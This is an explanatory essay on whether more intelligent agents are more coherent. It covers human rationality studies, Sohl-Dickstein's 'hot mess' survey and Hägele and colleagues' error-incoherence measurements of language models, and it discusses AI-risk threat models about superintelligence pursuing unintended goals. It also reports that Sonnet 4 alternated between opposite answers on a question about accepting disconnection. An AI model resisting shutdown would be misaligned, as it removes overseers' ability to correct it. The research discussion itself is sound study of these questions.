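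### Coherent but not intelligent

A thermostat has more single-goal coherence than a cat but is less intelligent. It is easy to describe a thermostat as pursuing one fixed goal, and much harder to describe a cat that way. Legg and Hutter's formula could give the thermostat a small positive intelligence score, but the cat would score far higher.

Philosophers often tell the story of a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and it may repeat this dozens of times. Real wasps vary, and some give up the extra checks. The steps fit together well enough to feed the wasp's young, so the wasp's behaviour is coordinated even though it shows little ability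 to learn. But the coordination fails when someone interferes, which suggests that staying coordinated in many different conditions may take some intelligence that familiar conditions do not require.

A program that answers "seven" to every question is coherent in another way. It gives the same wrong answer every time you ask how many legs a spider has, so none of its error comes from variation between attempts, and its error-incoherence is zero. But it also gives seven as the answer to both "two plus two" and "two plus three". If we treat its answers as beliefs, they contradict each other.

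People who think that intelligence requires coherence can accept all three examples, because they don't claim that coherence is enough for intelligence. They have more reason to resist examples of intelligence without coherence.

### Intelligent but not coherent

In 1481 the monks of San Donato a Scopeto, near Florence, commissioned an altarpiece from Leonardo da Vinci. He left for Milan about a year later without finishing it, and Filippino Lippi completed a replacement in 1496. Leonardo abandoned many other projects too. If he was more intelligent than Lippi, then the more intelligent painter had less long-task persistence. Intelligence here means capability, since few people doubt that Leonardo could have finished the painting.

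A defender of the link could reply that Leonardo was merely brilliant, and that real intelligence includes finishing things. This treats intelligence as competence, but Leonardo achieved more than Lippi over his lifetime, despite the waste, so the reply works only if intelligence means competence at finishing commissions. The defender could also reply that Leonardo really wanted to learn, not to finish paintings, and pursued that aim steadily. This may well be true, but it needs evidence besides the unfinished paintings. Otherwise one could invent a suitable goal for anyone who abandons anything, just as one can invent a utility function for a rock.

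Large companies often have conflicts between departments. In the early 2000s Sony made portable music players and also owned a record company that feared piracy. Sony's players could not directly play MP3 files, the most popular digital music format, and Apple's iPod outsold them. A market stall with one owner has no such conflicts, but it couldn't design a camera or finance a film. Sony is more competent than the stall over a wide range of tasks, but less coordinated internally.

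A defender might deny that a company has any intelligence beyond that of its staff, which raises the question of whether the same is true of an AI system made of many cooperating models. A defender might also say that Sony would have been more intelligent without the conflict. It would certainly have been more competent, but even with the conflict it was far more competent than the stall. The example therefore refutes the claim that the more intelligent of two systems is always better coordinated, but not the claim that a given system does better when its parts cooperate.

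A machine that answered any scientific question correctly and did nothing between questions would be very capable, but it would lack single-goal coherence because it would pursue nothing outside its answers. A defender could say that its one goal is to answer correctly, but if it never seeks out questions or protects its ability to answer them, that description predicts nothing beyond the answers themselves. A better reply is that lacking goals doesn't make the machine incoherent. In Fogal and Risberg's terms, it has no aims that could fit together or conflict. The example therefore separates intelligence from the pursuit of a goal but not from consistency, since the machine's answers, being correct, are also consistent with each other.

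### Reasoning errors and intelligence tests

These examples depend on judgements about who or what is intelligent. Tests of large groups of people depend less on such judgements, but they measure proxies for intelligence and coherence.

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, argue that intelligence tests leave out important kinds of thinking as well as qualities such as empathy and motivation. They would measure this thinking separately with a "rationality quotient". They define rationality as choosing suitable actions given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. This is broader than coherence, since it includes knowing some statistics, for example, but it also includes having consistent preferences and degrees of confidence.

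In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs five cents. Many students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got this wrong because they didn't do arithmetic that was easy for them.

In two earlier experiments, Stanovich and West gave reasoning tests to about 180 and 530 university students. They compared the results with scores on the SAT, an American university entrance examination that is closely related to intelligence tests. The table shows the correlations from the larger experiment. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

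| What a good reasoner does | Correlation with SAT score |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a conclusion follows, even if it is unbelievable | 0.41 |
| Trusts a large survey over one friend's vivid story | 0.38 |
| Judges an argument apart from their own opinion | 0.37 |
| Sees from a table of results whether two things go together | 0.24 |
| Changes one factor at a time when testing an idea | 0.22 |
| Doesn't blame a decision more because a better outcome is easy to imagine | 0.21 |
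| Judges a decision by what was known, not by how it turned out | 0.17 |
| All seven combined | 0.55 |

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many other biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. Two of these are clear cases of incoherence. In the conjunction effect, people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a framing effect, people choose differently when the same option is described in different words, such as "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die". Stanovich and West also list continuing with something because of money already spent, and violating the axioms of expected utility theory by overvaluing certainty, as in the Allais paradox.

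In a further experiment, more able people did avoid certain errors. For instance, they were less likely to prefer a bowl with 8 winning beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10, and less likely to match probabilities. If a light is red 70 per cent of the time and green otherwise, someone who guesses red on 70 per cent of occasions will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while someone who always guesses red will be right 70 per cent of the time.

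A study's design affects what it shows about coherence. Stanovich and West found that framing effects and several other biases were largely independent of intelligence when each person saw only one version of the question. In that design, researchers compare the answers of two groups, so they can't observe whether any individual gives contradictory answers. People who see both versions can notice that they are equivalent, and intelligence may help more with that. According to *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (2023), a later study by Toplak and colleagues found that verbal and non-verbal intelligence did predict resistance to framing. But in *Memory reflected in our decisions* (2010), Corbin, McElroy and Black tested 86 people and found clear framing effects only among those with better working memory. The study is too small to settle much, but it suggests that people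 with more cognitive ability aren't always less biased.

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side. Stanovich's group found this bias on 15 policy questions in a very large sample of university students, and it was no smaller among the more able students on any of them.

### Critics who find a closer relation

The low correlations between reasoning tests and intelligence tests are weaker evidence that coherence and intelligence are distinct than they look. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* reports that almost any mental task correlates at between 0.1 and 0.4 with intelligence tests. Stanovich and West found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 for many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Those tests are therefore about as closely related to intelligence as most other mental tasks.

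Short tests also give noisy scores, which makes correlations look smaller. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, used a reasoning test with a reliability of only 0.46 and a standard puzzle test of intelligence with a reliability of 0.81. The observed correlation between them was 0.33, which the correction raises to 0.33 ÷ √(0.46 × 0.81), or about 0.54.

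Burgoyne and colleagues gave ten tests of mental ability and four of rationality to 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and Atlanta. About half had never been to college, so their abilities varied more than those of students alone. The researchers then estimated what the tests of each kind had in common, which removes much of the noise. The correlation between general intelligence and rationality was again 0.54, so the two shared about 29 per cent of their variation. A model in which the two were the same fitted the data significantly worse.

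The fourth rationality test had to be left out because better reasoners did worse on it. One question concerned a disease that affects 1 per cent of people and a screening test that is 99.5 per cent accurate. Someone who tests positive has about a 67 per cent chance of having the disease. A person who ignores how rare the disease is will answer 99.5 and be wrong by more than 32 points, while one who guesses 50 will be wrong by 17. This may partly explain why better reasoners did worse, although other ways of scoring the test gave similar results. The three remaining tests mostly measured reasoning about probability.

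The psychologist Timothy Bates goes further in *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*. He gave a large sample of twins an intelligence test and a test of whether they approached problems carefully instead of leaping to conclusions. He concluded that this kind of rationality is not a separate ability, and that tests of it measure general intelligence well. PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* quotes him as saying that researchers on rationality and intelligence have "been working on the same problem". But his rationality test consisted of problems with right answers, as intelligence tests do, and did not measure whether the twins kept their promises or had compatible ambitions.

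Rationality may not be a single trait that can be compared with intelligence. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* describes a study of 3,346 people in which ten biases had little correlation with one another. Measurement noise may also explain some of this lack of correlation. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies covering 41 biases and concluded that some biases still lack a reliable measure.

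The critics are right that the relation is closer than the correlations for single biases suggest. Stanovich and West's own figure of 0.55 for seven tests combined is close to Burgoyne and colleagues' result. But a correlation of this size still allows many exceptions. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that nearly a third of people with above-average intelligence are below average in rationality, compared with half if there were no correlation.

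### Consistent choices in a Dutch panel

Most reasoning tests have a right answer, so they measure accuracy as well as consistency. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested preference coherence more directly, using a task with no right answer. The participants were 1,182 adults from a panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, and only the points in one account, picked by the computer with equal chances, would count. For example, the participant might be able to put 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or any mix on the line between those two options. The amounts on offer changed each round, and at the end the computer paid each participant for one round.

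Here is how somebody could be inconsistent:

- In one round, each point in the second account costs as much as two in the first, and the budget is 100. The participant takes 20 points in the first account and 40 in the second, which costs 20 + 80 = 100. A mix of 40 and 20 would have cost only 80.
- In another round, the prices are reversed. The participant takes 40 in the first account and 20 in the second, which costs 80 + 20 = 100. The earlier mix of 20 and 40 would now have cost only 80.

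Each time, the participant rejected the other mix even though it was cheaper. No utility function that values more points above fewer can explain both choices. The contradiction disappears if we shrink both budgets by 20 per cent, to 80, because the rejected mix then leaves nothing to spare. These two choices therefore get a consistency score of 0.80, where 1 means perfectly consistent.

The average score was 0.881. Participants with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, a real but small gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). Participants with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes, and the gap between older and younger participants was 5.1 points.

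Consistency was more strongly related to wealth. In the main analysis of 517 households, those in which the person managing the finances had a consistency score one standard deviation higher had about 18 per cent more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. Adding measures of past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness hardly changed the result. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the task measures an ability to make good decisions that also matters outside the experiment. That is plausible, but the study could not show that consistency itself made anyone richer.

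Choi and colleagues also had 467 participants' scores on a three-question test of something close to intelligence, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. The correlation between these scores and consistency was only 0.193. The true correlation is probably higher, because such a short test is noisy, but each measure still had some relation to wealth after the researchers controlled for the other.

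Some participants were coherent without choosing well. Anyone who always put every point in the first account would get a perfect consistency score, because they would be maximising the points in that account. But in many rounds they would be putting everything in the account that offers fewer points for the same chance of winning. Twenty-nine people almost always chose the same account in this way. They resemble the program that always answers "seven", though a few may just have wanted to finish quickly.

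### Becoming more capable and becoming more coherent

All these studies compare different people at one time. The forum writer 1a3orn looks instead at what people do to improve, and sees little overlap between how they try to get more done in the world and how they try to become more coherent. To get more done, people study, earn money and befriend the powerful. To become more coherent, they go for long walks to think about what they have really wanted, try very different ways of living, or take psychedelic mushrooms. 1a3orn therefore doubts that making AI systems more capable will make them coherent.

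1a3orn adds that pursuing intelligence and pursuing coherence compete for time. Some people spend their whole lives seeking inner harmony and achieve little else. Both humans and language models also acquire a tangle of habits from others long before they can reflect on them, and the tangle is hard to sort out later.

One commenter replied that this misdescribes coherence, which mostly means not undermining your own goals. A coherent person avoids dominated strategies but may want many things, including enough leisure to avoid burning out. By this standard, taking mushrooms is usually a poor way to become coherent, and most very effective people are coherent most of the time.

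The disagreement is partly about what "coherent" means. For 1a3orn, a coherent mind has no conflicting drives and acts for the same purposes at all times, which is close to single-goal coherence. The reply is about preference coherence and avoiding waste. The father who gardens and plays in a band may waste very little and still have no single purpose. The commenter also counts studying or making allies as a pursuit of ability only when it works. That comes close to making the link true by definition, because it excludes efforts that fail through incoherence.

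One remaining substantive question is whether reducing inner conflict makes people more capable. Another commenter noted that successful entrepreneurs in San Francisco are often keen on meditation and psychedelics. 1a3orn suspected that they take these up after succeeding, because inner harmony is pleasant, and that people who seek power through inner harmony seldom get much of it. The commenter answered that somebody who lies in bed all day in despair can't pursue any goal, so escaping that state makes them more capable. People who look for such remedies are also more likely to need them, so their modest achievements don't show that the remedies fail. This is a good reply. A more ordinary example is the commenter who began leaving his phone outside the bedroom because he knew he would want to browse Twitter at midnight.

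Two qualities developed by different methods are not necessarily independent. Runners strengthen their legs and lungs with different exercises, but need both to win a marathon. Still, 1a3orn's comparison gives a reason to doubt that pursuing ability automatically produces a single purpose. Another commenter objected that a person can be extremely coherent for twenty minutes while multiplying two ten-digit numbers, and asked why something similar couldn't govern a whole mind. 1a3orn agreed that it could, but saw no reason to expect this from training that did not aim at it.

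### Which senses separate

Capability is clearly distinct from long-task persistence and from single-goal coherence, as Leonardo and the answering machine illustrate. Even competence over a wide range of tasks is distinct from internal coordination, because a large company can waste a great deal and still do far more than a market stall. Preference coherence is less clearly separate from intelligence, since the human evidence indicates that more intelligent people tend to be somewhat more consistent, with many exceptions.

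All of these cases are consistent with two links between intelligence and coherence. Competence at long tasks includes persisting with them, and very accurate beliefs cannot contradict each other much. Someone who defends only one of these narrow claims can accept every example here. The correlations come from tests of people, so they don't show what would happen in a mind far more capable than any person's.

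## A survey that ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models

Tests of people cannot show whether a person is more coherent than an ant or less coherent than a government. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey to compare things as different as these. His hypothesis, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, was that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. One reason he gave was that humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they keep changing their aims and sabotaging themselves. He also observed that when a language model does something unexpected, the action is usually just ill-conceived and hardly ever serves some other clear goal. A slightly different wording of the request might have changed it.

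No accepted measure of intelligence or coherence works for ants, governments and language models alike, so Sohl-Dickstein asked people for their judgements. He thought this fair because the arguments about AI risk that he wanted to test rely on the same vague, everyday notions.

### How the survey worked

He recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them each wrote a list: one of well-known AI models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of institutions such as companies and governments. The lists had 60 entries in all. Five volunteers, including the one who had listed the organisms, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reprint the survey and give the number of volunteers as 15, apparently because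 one person had two roles.)

The instructions to the first group read: "This question is about capability. It is explicitly not about competence." Raters were to disregard, as far as possible, how effectively each entity used its intelligence. The second group got one question in three versions, which Sohl-Dickstein hoped would make it less ambiguous:

1. How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"?
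2. How well does its behaviour fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"?
3. How far is it from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Sohl-Dickstein sensibly withheld his hypothesis from the volunteers, shuffled the entries for each rater, and asked nobody to rank both qualities, so no rater could fit one ranking to the other. He was also wise to tell the first group to ignore competence, because self-sabotage lowers competence by definition. Some raters may have found this hard, since it is difficult to separate what a government could do from what it does. But counting competence would have made incoherent entities look less intelligent, so it can't explain a finding in the opposite direction.

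### What the rankings showed

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's ranks. Within each group (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entities ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. The US Congress, for example, ranked among the least coherent organisations. He took the result as a reason to worry less about a superintelligence that single-mindedly pursues the wrong goal.

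Raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent, so the three categories did not fall on one line. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this, because greater intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. He added that evolution doesn't always favour coherence, and gave the peacock's tail as an example of a trait that can harm a species. He trusted comparisons between categories less than comparisons within them. At least one rater had ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual person because organisations consist of people.

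The intelligence rankings of AI models are strange. Only two of the five raters put GPT-3, a language model from 2020, above an oak tree. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, so the other three were probably not judging capability. They may have thought a program has no intelligence. AI models have also become much more capable since 2023, so a trend among models from that time is weak evidence about today's models.

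The evidence about people is weak too. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that the relation held among humans, but one reader who looked at the humans separately found little sign of it. The volunteer who listed them was uncomfortable naming anyone unusually stupid, so the people on the list ranged only from average intelligence upwards.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across categories, but their rankings for coherence differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the trend was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the averages. He also thought that so much disagreement should make people suspicious of what the question had measured. Pure guesswork would weaken a correlation rather than create one, so the greater danger is that the raters were answering different questions. Suppose three raters rank entities by how single-minded they are, and three by how little effort they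 waste. A charity with rival offices might come 5th on the first ranking and 55th on the second. Its average rank would be 30, which would make it indistinguishable from an entity ranked 30th on both.

### What the coherence raters may have judged

The three versions of the coherence question cover different kinds of coherence. The first is about single-goal coherence. The second allows any number of goals if they are consistent, so it is closer to preference coherence. The third is mainly about internal coordination. The father who gardens and plays in a band would rate low on the first version and high on the other two. The charity would rate high on the first and low on the third.

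A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* divides the versions slightly differently. The commenter thinks the first two both bring to mind an agent that wants something specific and well defined, which is why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. If the raters mostly had those versions in mind, they may have found only that more intelligent things can pursue more complicated and less closely related goals, which is not surprising.

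For AI models, the first version nearly guarantees the result. A program that only sorts small pictures into ten kinds has an obvious purpose. A language model that drafts letters, translates and corrects code is more capable partly because it does so many things, which is also why no single goal describes it well. Raters who followed both sets of instructions perfectly would rank the language model higher for intelligence and lower for coherence, even if neither program ever worked against itself.

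Raters may also have judged how easy an entity is to describe. We can describe a ball rolling downhill as minimising its potential energy, but no description that short fits a person. One reader of the survey imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that releases water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water, whereas a thirsty rat might learn to. The rat is much better at pursuing water in unfamiliar conditions, but the tree may seem more coherent because it is easier to describe.

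Another reader compared a person who leaves a window open while the heating is on with a thermostat that heats a room with an open window. Both waste the same amount of heat, but we call only the person muddled, because only the person could have closed the window. An entity with more abilities has more ways to fall short of them, and its failures look more like disarray.

Intelligent creatures also behave in more varied ways. Their ability to do more in the same place explains this better than the suggestion that they live in more varied surroundings. Amoebas live almost everywhere that people do, and ants live in more kinds of places than sloths. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and that we may understand fewer of their actions. For example, a crow that drops a walnut on a road may seem to be throwing away its food, but it comes back to eat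 after a car cracks the shell.

The raters could still be right. Another commenter on the same post thinks they were judging something real, and probably agrees with most of their rankings. Google is more capable now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts probably work together less well than they could. Likewise, a student who learns some theorems superficially can solve more problems, but the new knowledge connects poorly with the rest of what they know. The first commenter replied that this is a missed opportunity rather than a conflict, because the theorems do not damage what the student already understood. The survey may therefore have detected a fall in relative coherence, meaning how well a system organises the parts it has, but it is hard to tell with three versions of the question and so much disagreement.

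### How the choice of entities can create a correlation

The way the volunteers chose the entities could also produce a negative correlation. People can list only the organisations they have heard of, and an organisation may become well known either because it is intelligent or because it is coherent. Suppose there are 100 organisations, and the two qualities are unrelated:

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
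|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 25 | 25 |
| Unintelligent | 25 | 25 |

Half of the intelligent organisations are coherent, and so are half of the unintelligent ones, so the correlation is 0. If nobody lists the 25 organisations with neither quality, because they failed or stayed obscure, 75 remain. Half of the 50 intelligent ones are still coherent, but all 25 unintelligent ones are. The correlation among the listed organisations is −0.5, although intelligence has not made any organisation less coherent. Even if five of the 25 omitted organisations were listed, the correlation would be about −0.33.

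The same could have happened with AI models and people, because Sohl-Dickstein asked the volunteers for well-known ones. But it explains the trend among animals and plants poorly, since ants and oak trees are familiar because they are common, not because people admire their intelligence or coherence. Ease of description is the more likely source of error for animals and plants.

### Judgements and properties

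The survey found a correlation between people's judgements of intelligence and coherence, which may not reflect a correlation between the properties themselves. Suppose one group of people ranks jobs by danger and another ranks them by pay. The two rankings might correlate because dangerous jobs do pay more, or because both groups have seen the same films about dangerous, well-paid jobs. We could check the job rankings against wage and accident records, but there are no comparable records for coherence.

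Judgements can still be good evidence. Experienced nurses can often tell which patients are getting worse, and doctors can check the nurses' impressions against what happens next. But the survey's raters disagreed about coherence, and they had little evidence for some entries, since it is hard to know what would make one image-recognition program more coherent than another. The raters' errors may also have depended on intelligence, if people find an intelligent creature's purposes harder to understand, and averaging over more raters would not remove such errors.

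Using separate groups of raters did not remove this problem. Someone who ranks people only by coherence still knows which of them are famous for their intellect, and may have picked up the stereotype of the absent-minded professor. A stereotype shared by both groups can make their rankings correlated even though the groups never confer.

Each expert in the survey ranked by either intelligence or coherence, so none judged how the two are related in AI systems. A later summary by Hägele and colleagues nonetheless reports that experts judged more intelligent AI systems to be less coherent. Their paper also reverses the coherence ranks and labels the result "error-incoherence", its term for the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. Sohl-Dickstein did not ask the raters about this.

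### What a better study would need

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged most of these limits. He called the survey a pilot study, based on the subjective judgements of a few people with similar backgrounds, and described its results as suggestive. He noted that the trend might reverse at some level of intelligence, if very intelligent entities examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. Less coherent entities might also still be more effective, he noted, if their greater ability outweighs the effort lost to incoherence, as it does for the gifted but self-defeating agent.

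He proposed a larger survey with more varied raters and entities, more precise definitions, and hypotheses registered in advance. Raters would answer questions such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter, instead of sorting a long list, and researchers would turn the answers into scores like chess ratings. His most useful proposal was to give different raters different definitions of coherence. If the negative relation appeared when raters judged singleness of purpose but not when they judged self-sabotage, that would settle much of the dispute over the survey.

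Sohl-Dickstein thought it would be better still to replace judgements with measurements. For intelligence, researchers could use IQ in people, brain size relative to body size in animals, and the number of parameters (adjustable values) or the amount of computation used in training for AI models. Coherence is harder to measure. For AI models, he suggested testing whether performance stays the same when a researcher slightly changes the task or the random numbers used in training. For animals and organisations, researchers could find the scarcest resource, such as food, time or money, and calculate how much of it they use for things unrelated to survival and reproduction, or to the organisation's mission. If a charity's staff work 1,000 hours a week and spend 300 of them on disputes between offices, its incoherence would be 30 per cent. Someone still has to decide what counts as unrelated,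 and Sohl-Dickstein gave fundraising and animals' play as doubtful cases.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with new raters or tested different definitions of coherence on them. Hägele and colleagues reused the 2023 rankings and also followed the proposal to measure AI models directly, by checking how much a model's errors vary across repeated attempts at the same task. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) still describes the hot mess theory as a conjecture and says that researchers dispute whether coherence rises or falls with capability.

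## Measuring incoherence as inconsistent error

Measuring how much a model's answers vary avoids the survey's main weakness, because nobody has to judge how coherent the model seems. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, took such measurements in the summer of 2025 during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by doing things that serve no goal.

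### Two parts of an error

Suppose you weigh a 100-gram block repeatedly on each of three kitchen scales. The first always reads 103 grams, so its error is consistent. The second reads 97 half the time and 103 the other half, so its error is inconsistent. The third reads 100 half the time and 106 the other half. It has both kinds of error, since its readings are too high on average and also vary.

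Statisticians separate the two parts with this formula:

error = bias² + variance

- Error is the average squared distance between a result and the right answer.
- Bias is the distance between the average result and the right answer.
- Variance is the average squared distance between a single result and the average result.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

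| Scale | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 103 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 97 or 103 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 or 106 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

The score depends on the makeup of the error, not its size. A fourth scale that read 99.9 grams half the time and 100.1 grams the other half would also score 1, even though it would be by far the most accurate of the four.

### Why a better model can have a higher score

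Many tasks have only two results, pass and fail. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the right answer is always 1, and suppose that a model passes a certain question with probability p. Then:

- A failure is 1 away from the right answer and a pass is 0 away, so the error is 1 − p.
- The average result is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)².
- The variance is the rest of the error, (1 − p) − (1 − p)², which equals p(1 − p).
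- Error-incoherence is p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p), which equals p.

On a single question, then, error-incoherence is simply the pass rate. A model that used to pass one attempt in ten and now passes nine in ten has gone from 0.1 to 0.9. (A model that always passes has no error to divide, so it has no score.)

Incoherence on a whole test is the total variance divided by the total error, each summed over all the questions. Suppose a small model, S, and a large one, L, take a 100-question test. Both always answer the first 50 questions correctly. On the other 50, S is always wrong, while L answers each correctly with probability 0.8.

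| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |

L makes a fifth as many errors as S and does at least as well on every question, but it scores as more "incoherent". Its score means that if you picked one of L's failures at random and had L retry that question, it would pass 80 per cent of the time. If S retried one of its own failures, it would fail every time.

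Improvement can lower the score. A model that passes each of the 100 questions half the time has an error of 50 and a score of 0.5. If more training made it always pass 95 questions and always fail the other 5, its error would be 5 and its score 0. The score tends to rise when a model turns certain failures into likely passes, and to fall when it turns likely passes into certain ones.

These numbers are only an illustration. Hägele and colleagues use squared error for programming tasks, where each automatic test of the model's code either passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 90 per cent on half its attempts and 10 per cent on the others. Variance then makes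 up 39 per cent of the squared error and 42 per cent of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers calculated both for the multiple-choice tests and found similar trends.

### The models and the tasks

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All of these date from 2025 and are now well behind the best models. The tasks were:

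- GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level
- MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test, from which they took 100 questions in each of 57 subjects
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real software for a model to repair
- questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being shut down, with the answer labelled as safe counting as right

Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers showed the model ten different sets of example questions and let it answer three times after each. The variance therefore includes both the effect of changing the examples and the randomness in how a model generates text. To check that 30 attempts were enough, the researchers ran o3-mini 100 times on GPQA. The averages over all questions settled after about 30 attempts, but the figures for single questions did not always.

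In one of their examples, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. They chose this question because its answers were among the most variable, but it shows that a single answer from a model may be poor evidence of its next answer.

### Longer reasoning

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, and found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every model and on every kind of task. In the programming tasks, it also rose with the number of actions the model took. The researchers call this their most robust finding.

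The finding was not inevitable, though a commenter thought it trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and variance measures mistakes. Making more mistakes does not by itself mean that a larger share of them are inconsistent, because a mistake can also be consistent. With pass/fail scoring, if a question became harder and the pass rate dropped from 0.8 to 0.3, error-incoherence on that question would also drop from 0.8 to 0.3.

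Difficulty could still explain it indirectly, since the models also got the questions with long reasoning wrong more often. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning.

Error-incoherence can change even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model picks the right answer, A, on 40 per cent of its attempts at a question with four options. If all its wrong answers are B, its error-incoherence, measured by squared distance, is 0.4. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over B, C and D, the score is 0.6, because its mistakes are less consistent.

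Another critic raised a similar objection on the forum LessWrong. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can reach any of them. If so, longer attempts would produce more varied answers from any model because of how the questions are built. The critic accepts the correlation but concludes that the experiments don't establish what explains it.

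A model might also write more because it is unsure, and its uncertainty might make its answers vary. Another of the paper's experiments supports this reading. When the researchers allowed a model to reason more, its accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Errors were less consistent when a model extended its reasoning by itself. Longer reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but these experiments don't show that it causes the inconsistency.

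### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them, which they used as a rough measure of difficulty. Human difficulty labels for the GPQA questions were a poor guide to how long models reasoned. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on the easier groups, but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group. Bias and variance both shrank as the models grew, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly.

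Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 4. Its error is 12, and its error-incoherence is 4/12, or one third. If a larger model has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 2, its error is 4, and its error-incoherence is 2/4, or one half. The larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is higher.

Qwen3 showed a similar pattern on GPQA. Google's Gemma 3 models also showed a rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted a model's error-incoherence better than model size did.

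In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that on MMLU the Gemma models' error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth. He thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. He first wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but softened this claim after a commenter showed that several comparisons had no clear direction.

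One of the researchers replied that it depends on how one weighs the experiments, because two of the three settings show a clear positive relation between intelligence and error-incoherence and the third is mixed. This count is unconvincing because the mixed setting is the one with language models. The other two are the 2023 survey, which did not measure error, and an experiment with tiny models trained for a single artificial task. The researcher's more cautious statement, that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce error-incoherence on a fixed set of tasks, is well supported.

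The contrast between easy and hard questions may also be flawed, because the researchers assumed for simplicity that the official answers contain no mistakes. If an official answer is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will seem to make a perfectly consistent error. A strong model makes few real mistakes on easy questions, so wrong official answers could account for much of its remaining error there and push its score towards 0. This might explain part of the fall on easy questions, though nobody seems to have checked how much.

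### Small models that imitate an optimiser

The experiment with tiny models uses an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest value of some quantity. Each step is the same length and goes in the direction in which the quantity falls fastest. The researchers generated 20,000 sequences of these steps and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step. They then let each model generate its own steps from 4,096 starting points, for 2,048 steps each time, and compared where it finished with the lowest point.

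The larger models followed the right path for longer and finished closer to the bottom. The smaller models soon lost the path and got stuck, which kept their variance down. The larger models' bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence was higher. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they become reliable at reaching it.

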